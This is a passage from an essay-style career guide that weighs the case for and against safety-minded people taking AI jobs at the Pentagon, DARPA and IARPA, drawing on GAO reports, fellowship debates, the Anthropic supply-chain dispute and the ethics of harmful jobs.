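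But the SETA route can be closed to newcomers. ATR's *Technical SETA*, an advertisement for a job supporting a DARPA manager, requires candidates to already have a Top Secret/SCI clearance and be willing to take a polygraph. A graduate without a clearance would need to find a firm willing to sponsor them. Horizon reports that many DARPA managers had a clearance before they were hired but that it is not strictly required, while IARPA recruits heavily from intelligence agencies and their contractors, partly because most of those people already have one. A newcomer without a clearance may do better to join a performer or apply for DARPA's Innovation Fellows program, for people earlier in their careers.

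Fellowships are the usual shortcut into policy work, but some older recommendations are out of date. In 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested the Presidential Management Fellows program, which brought people with new graduate degrees into federal agencies. President Trump ordered the program ended in February 2025, though the newer career review still mentions it. In March 2025 he also ordered the Wilson Center, a think tank on the 2023 list, to shrink to the minimum the law requires.

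The 2025 guide recommended the Horizon and TechCongress fellowships as quick ways in. In 2026 Horizon also offered a part-time, remote Career Accelerator with mentoring and up to $100,000 in career development funding, but applications closed in June. Competition can be fierce, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* shows, though those fellows develop policy proposals at a nonprofit, not inside the government. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought the field was far from having too many people. That may still be true of senior experts, but it looks doubtful for beginners.

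Graduate school can get people into government at a higher level. 80,000 Hours recommended graduate degrees in law, security studies, public policy, international relations or machine learning, preferably from top-ranked schools. It advised against entry-level jobs in the executive branch, where promotion is slow, and the newer review gives the same advice about low-level civil service jobs. The two CDAO postings with published salaries are well above entry level, at the equivalent of GS-13 or higher.

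80,000 Hours also advised against joining the military as a way into AI policy. Recruits have many ranks to climb and at first do work unrelated to AI. But people who have already served have experience that national security employers value highly, and DARPA takes mid-ranking officers as program managers.

Think tanks and Congress offer a way to influence the Pentagon without working there. Think tanks help junior researchers publish and meet officials, and new administrations often hire from them. In Congress, the Armed Services committees oversee autonomous weapons and military purchasing, and the Appropriations committees control the funding. According to the 2025 guide, many congressional jobs require only a bachelor's degree, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. For someone who wants tighter rules on military AI, a job in Congress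 may be a better choice than one in the Super Intelligence Office, because Congress can write those rules into law.

### Where advisers disagree

80,000 Hours sends its readers to Horizon's Emerging Tech Policy Careers website for practical detail, so the two sources are not fully independent. Horizon's guides explain how each agency works and how to apply, but cover less about which jobs reduce catastrophic risk. They can also be out of date. *US Federal Agency Profiles*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's series of audio versions of the guides, includes a Department of Defense guide from August 2024 and an Office of the Secretary of Defense guide from October 2024. Both predate the CDAO's demotion, its new name and the change in what Responsible AI means.

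Whether a PhD is worth getting depends on the job. 80,000 Hours thinks it is generally not worth the six or more years it can take for someone who wants a policy career, except for some research-heavy and executive branch jobs. Program management is one of those exceptions, since most program managers have a PhD and IARPA asks for an advanced technical degree. A master's degree is probably enough for a policy job at the Super Intelligence Office.

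Advisers also disagree about specializing. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, a February 2026 newsletter, told readers to put career capital before specialization. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Horizon the opposite, arguing that AI touches so many areas that a newcomer can quickly become the leading expert on a neglected one, and that deep work stands out because many people have only broad opinions. His advice suits program managers better, because the agencies hire them for a specific idea. An analyst who writes memos on whatever the office's leaders need may benefit more from general policy skills.

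Officials who spoke to 80,000 Hours recommended finding a fast-rising superior, winning that person's trust and becoming indispensable. But this is risky in an office whose website recently stopped naming most of its leaders. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon recommends choosing a specific change to make within two years, since people who only respond to requests can leave government having changed little. Kumar Garg, who used to help develop ideas for the State of the Union address, also prefers goals to a "portfolio" of topics.

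Chilson also warned engineers that they often expect a law to work like code and forget that the officials who enforce it may read it differently from the people who wrote it. The Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves plenty of room for different interpretations.

Horizon is more enthusiastic about program management than 80,000 Hours is about government work in general. Horizon says program managers face "little red tape", while 80,000 Hours warns that most decisions involve so many people that one employee's work usually has little effect on the outcome. Both can be right, because they describe different jobs. But Horizon exists to bring people into government, Fisher was about to return to DARPA as deputy director of the office where she had worked, and people who disliked the job are less likely to write guides to it.

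### Who is a poor fit

People who are not US citizens effectively cannot work at any of the three offices. Go Government's *International Students, Permanent Residents, Undocumented Students* notes that most executive branch jobs require citizenship, with limited exceptions, and only citizens can get a security clearance. Non-citizens may still be able to work at think tanks, and green card holders can get some jobs in Congress. Some non-citizens may also be able to work on DARPA-funded research, since Fisher chose teams for HACMS from around the world.

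These jobs also don't suit people who need regular proof that their work matters, or who can't stand slow procedures. 80,000 Hours warns that pay is low compared with industry and that people who want to rise quickly may work up to 80 hours a week.

The hardest requirement for many safety-minded people will be carrying out policies they oppose. 80,000 Hours tells readers to expect this from time to time, and at the Pentagon's AI office it could be part of the daily work. Whoever buys generative AI for the department has to follow Hegseth's "any lawful use" order, even if they agree with the vendor that some uses should be off limits. IARPA applicants face the problem when they apply, in the essay on the President's priorities. DARPA managers can more easily avoid such conflicts because they propose their own programs, though they still need their superiors' approval.

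## The case against, and the evidence on each disputed point

Some critics think safety-minded people should refuse these jobs. Part of their argument comes from 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which advises against almost any career whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. 80,000 Hours warns that such work can damage the reputation of a person and of any movement they belong to, and that spending all day around unethical colleagues may make people less ethical. It also says that anyone who expects unusually large benefits is probably too optimistic, and that a similar but less harmful job is often available.

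80,000 Hours also put weapons research sixth on a 2015 list of the most harmful jobs. It argued that new weapons spread until both sides have them, which usually makes wars more destructive, and that researchers may stumble on new means of mass destruction. Kestrel, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can), quoted the entry under Nick's *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War* (2026).

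80,000 Hours suggests judging the particular job rather than the whole industry. DARPA's work on AI pilots for air combat is clearly weapons research, but IARPA's TrojAI program, which looked for hidden behaviors in AI models, is not. Many jobs at the Pentagon's AI office are harder to classify because the office supplies both chatbots for paperwork and agents for planning attacks.

Another objection is that the institution will change employees more than they change it. The Forum debate began after OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. In it, NickLaing argued that people who join an organization whose aims they oppose may forget why they joined, and that hiding their intentions will wear them down. Alex Parry added that most machine learning engineers lack the resilience and social skills to build alliances in a hostile workplace, though he admitted this was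 a generalization.

Dicentra disagreed, saying that for a long time the case for working at OpenAI had not depended on trusting the company. The argument was that OpenAI might build the most powerful entity that has ever existed, so it needs a good safety team. This argument is weaker for the Pentagon because it buys its most advanced models from companies. The argument would become stronger if the government took over developing such models, or if their most dangerous uses turned out to be military.

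Critics have also attacked the fellowships that bring safety-minded people into government. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, some of whom worked at the Department of Defense. The fellowships' first funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests.

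Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursues no particular policy goals and does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. In the Forum thread *politico article on open phil horizon fellowship and ea*, one commenter called the conflict-of-interest worry "very reasonable" but guessed that Horizon's program was no riskier than what other industries do in Congress.

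Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint in 2024 about AI experts who entered government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law that let Kathleen Fisher keep her university post while at DARPA. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Cruz wrote that these experts might be serving their organizations' funders instead of the public. Benjamin Buchanan, who joined the Biden White House this way, said he had followed every ethics rule and that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts. The critics have shown financial ties, but not that any of these experts changed a decision to suit a funder. Applicants with this kind of funding will probably still be asked about it, especially while the Pentagon is fighting Anthropic in court.

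### Can insiders change decisions?

The best evidence on the Pentagon's AI office is the October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, which examined Responsible AI over two years. A 2023 memo gave the office ten posts for this work, including one for an AI ethicist. The office had filled three by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office restructured.

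The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of the findings, adds that during the gap, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

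GAO also surveyed ten military services, commands and agencies between June and August 2025, asking each about one use of AI. Nine had set up an oversight body or taken steps toward one. The answers about the systems themselves were less reassuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*:

- Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.
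- Four had not identified any operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The respondents also described their own organizations' systems, and they answered before the January 2026 strategy gave speed higher priority.

The officials' own forecast better fits the pessimistic reading of the vacancies, that the Pentagon does not want this work done. However, the Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and give the council a charter. If the office means to fill the posts, the vacancies could make each new hire more valuable, since a fourth employee would enlarge a staff of three by a third.

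The problems began before the current leadership. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in November 2024 that the CDAO was late with its AI policy and with a plan to carry out its AI strategy, which left the rest of the department unsure what the office was responsible for. The council also stopped meeting before Trump returned to office. This looks more like long neglect than a deliberate attempt to stop the work.

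The Pentagon deliberately cut its independent weapons-testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new weapons work before troops get them. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 civilian posts to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. Staffing had risen back to 45 posts by September. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after several years of little change.

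Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. GAO did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops unnoticed. But the remaining staff said they had to cover more weapons, often outside their expertise, and the office lost a directorate that handled emerging technologies. Hegseth acknowledged the tradeoff, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

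One capable tester or Responsible AI specialist cannot undo a cut ordered by the Secretary. The evidence is weaker on whether the remaining staff can change particular decisions. A staff of three might still stop a bad system, but outsiders can't check because the Pentagon does not publish records of staff objections and how it responded. Applicants can ask in an interview for a recent example of an objection and what followed. They can also watch whether the Super Intelligence Office fills the seven posts. GAO's findings and the testing cuts are weak evidence about program managers at DARPA and IARPA.

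### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon moved to stop using Anthropic's products after the company insisted on limits that many safety-minded people favor. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused. On March 3 he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

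Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split on the designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

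The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20 Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

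A Pentagon official who argued internally for Anthropic's limits would be unlikely to succeed under the present leadership, because they would be opposing the Secretary's stated policy while the Pentagon is defending its treatment of Anthropic in court. But the case does not show that Hegseth would punish staff for giving such advice privately, because Anthropic was a supplier that had refused a contract term and publicly criticized the Pentagon. Staff may also find it easier to argue for better testing than for restrictions on lawful uses, because Hegseth's order bars those restrictions, while the department's rules for autonomous weapons already require testing.

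### Does better military AI lower the risk or feed an arms race?

Supporters of defense work make two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that more reliable AI causes fewer accidents, such as mistaking a civilian for a soldier. The other is that the world is safer if the United States has better weapons than China or Russia, because strength deters war. A trojan detector helps make AI more reliable, while an AI fighter pilot mainly helps give the United States better weapons.

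An older objection to the deterrence argument is that weapons spread. 80,000 Hours fears a "race to the bottom" on safety and adds that even a mistaken belief in a race can speed it up, citing the nuclear arms race. People who build a weapon to deter China also cannot choose where the military will use it, and the United States has fought most of its wars since 1945 in poorer countries, not against great powers.

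Work on reliability can increase the military's use of AI, even though it seems the safer thing to work on. According to GAO, the department's 2022 plan presents Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A researcher who fixed that would remove one of the main reasons for holding back. If a system's error rate halves but the military uses it three times as often, the number of errors goes up by half. This may still be an improvement if the system replaces something worse, such as a less accurate weapon.

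The two sides also mean different things by reliability. Anthropic considers a model unreliable if it makes mistakes in combat. The appeals court's majority, siding with Hegseth, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Someone hired to make military AI reliable might have to remove refusals that a safety researcher would want to keep.

Better data could settle the dispute about accidents. The Pentagon would have to record each system's errors and near misses, and how often troops used it, before and after improvements in testing. The arms race is harder to study because researchers would need to know whether rivals expanded their programs in response to particular American ones or would have done so anyway, and the relevant documents may stay secret for decades. Until then, the case for work such as TrojAI is stronger than the case for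 new weapons. Other countries can use TrojAI's public results to make their own systems safer, and a better detector gives nobody much reason to build more weapons.

### Would someone else do the job equally well?

If a person turns down a harmful job, somebody else will usually take it, so refusing may prevent very little harm. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, developed this idea in a paper on "replaceability" and career choice. A critic on the Uehiro Centre's blog suggested that the idea led him to give too little weight to the harm some jobs cause. The same reasoning applies to the good a person does in a job, since a replacement may do just as much.

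How hard a hire is to replace depends on the job. If a safety-minded candidate doesn't take one of the vacant Responsible AI posts, it will probably stay empty. An engineer who builds computing infrastructure is probably easier to replace, though it is hard to be sure. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in May 2026. A DARPA manager who arrives with an original idea is the hardest to replace, because a different manager would probably run a different program. This doesn't apply to programs like AI Forge, which the White House asked for and somebody would have run anyway.

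The same person might also do more good elsewhere. Philosophy Talk's *Harmful Jobs, Net Impact* gives the example of a law graduate offered a job at the Environmental Protection Agency while its head, Scott Pruitt, was rolling back environmental rules. The graduate could try to soften his policies from within or join an agency whose work they support. People who want limits on military AI face much the same choice:

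- At an AI company, staff can influence how it trains its models and what it sells. But OpenAI reached its deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump blacklisting Anthropic, so one company's refusal did not keep advanced AI out of the military.
- In Congress, staff can help write rules that bind the Pentagon and all of its suppliers, though few bills become law.
- At the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, staff test advanced models, which is closer to the risks that worry most safety-minded people. The center does not decide how the military uses those models.

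A researcher with an idea for making AI systems easier to control may still do more at DARPA than at any of these, because DARPA can pay several teams to try it.

A good test would compare jobs that went to safety-minded candidates with similar jobs that went to the runners-up, to see whether the decisions or research programs differed. Without such a study, an applicant can at least ask how long the post has been empty and how many qualified people applied. If the hiring manager had several good candidates, the applicant should have a specific idea of what they would do differently from the others.

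### Is it wrong to take part even if the result is better?

Some people would refuse to build weapons even if they were sure their work would save lives overall. Their objection is about what a person may do, so evidence about accidents, arms races or replacements cannot refute it. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013) describes a common view that it is more wrong to cause a harm than it is right to bring about an equal benefit. On this view, a bomber should not knowingly kill 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others.

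80,000 Hours takes this view seriously but does not treat it as absolute. It suggests that benefits about 100 times larger than the harms would plausibly outweigh most moral objections, though the threshold could range from 10 to 1,000 times depending on a person's ethics. When the benefits are smaller than that, it tells readers to consider whether the harm is a means to their goal, whether the people harmed consent, and whether anyone is exploited or treated unjustly. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times larger might be enough.

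These questions separate the jobs fairly well. Someone who designs an AI fighter pilot intends it to shoot down enemy pilots, who have not consented, so the harm is a means. Someone who looks for trojans in AI models helps the same military but does not need anyone to die for the work to succeed. The test is too strict for people who think killing enemy soldiers in a just war wrongs nobody. For them, the question is whether the military will use the weapon in just wars, and a developer has to decide whether to work on it years before anyone knows. A pacifist would reject the weapons job whether or not the wars were considered just.

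No experiment can settle this. In a survey of 931 philosophers cited by 80,000 Hours, only 23.6% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, the view that only results matter. 80,000 Hours concludes that even consequentialists should be cautious. Applicants can still settle what their own answer depends on: which systems the job supports, whether they could decline particular assignments, and which orders would make them resign. 80,000 Hours also advises being especially suspicious of any argument for causing harm when the person making it stands to gain money, status or influence. That includes people who take a defense job partly for career capital.
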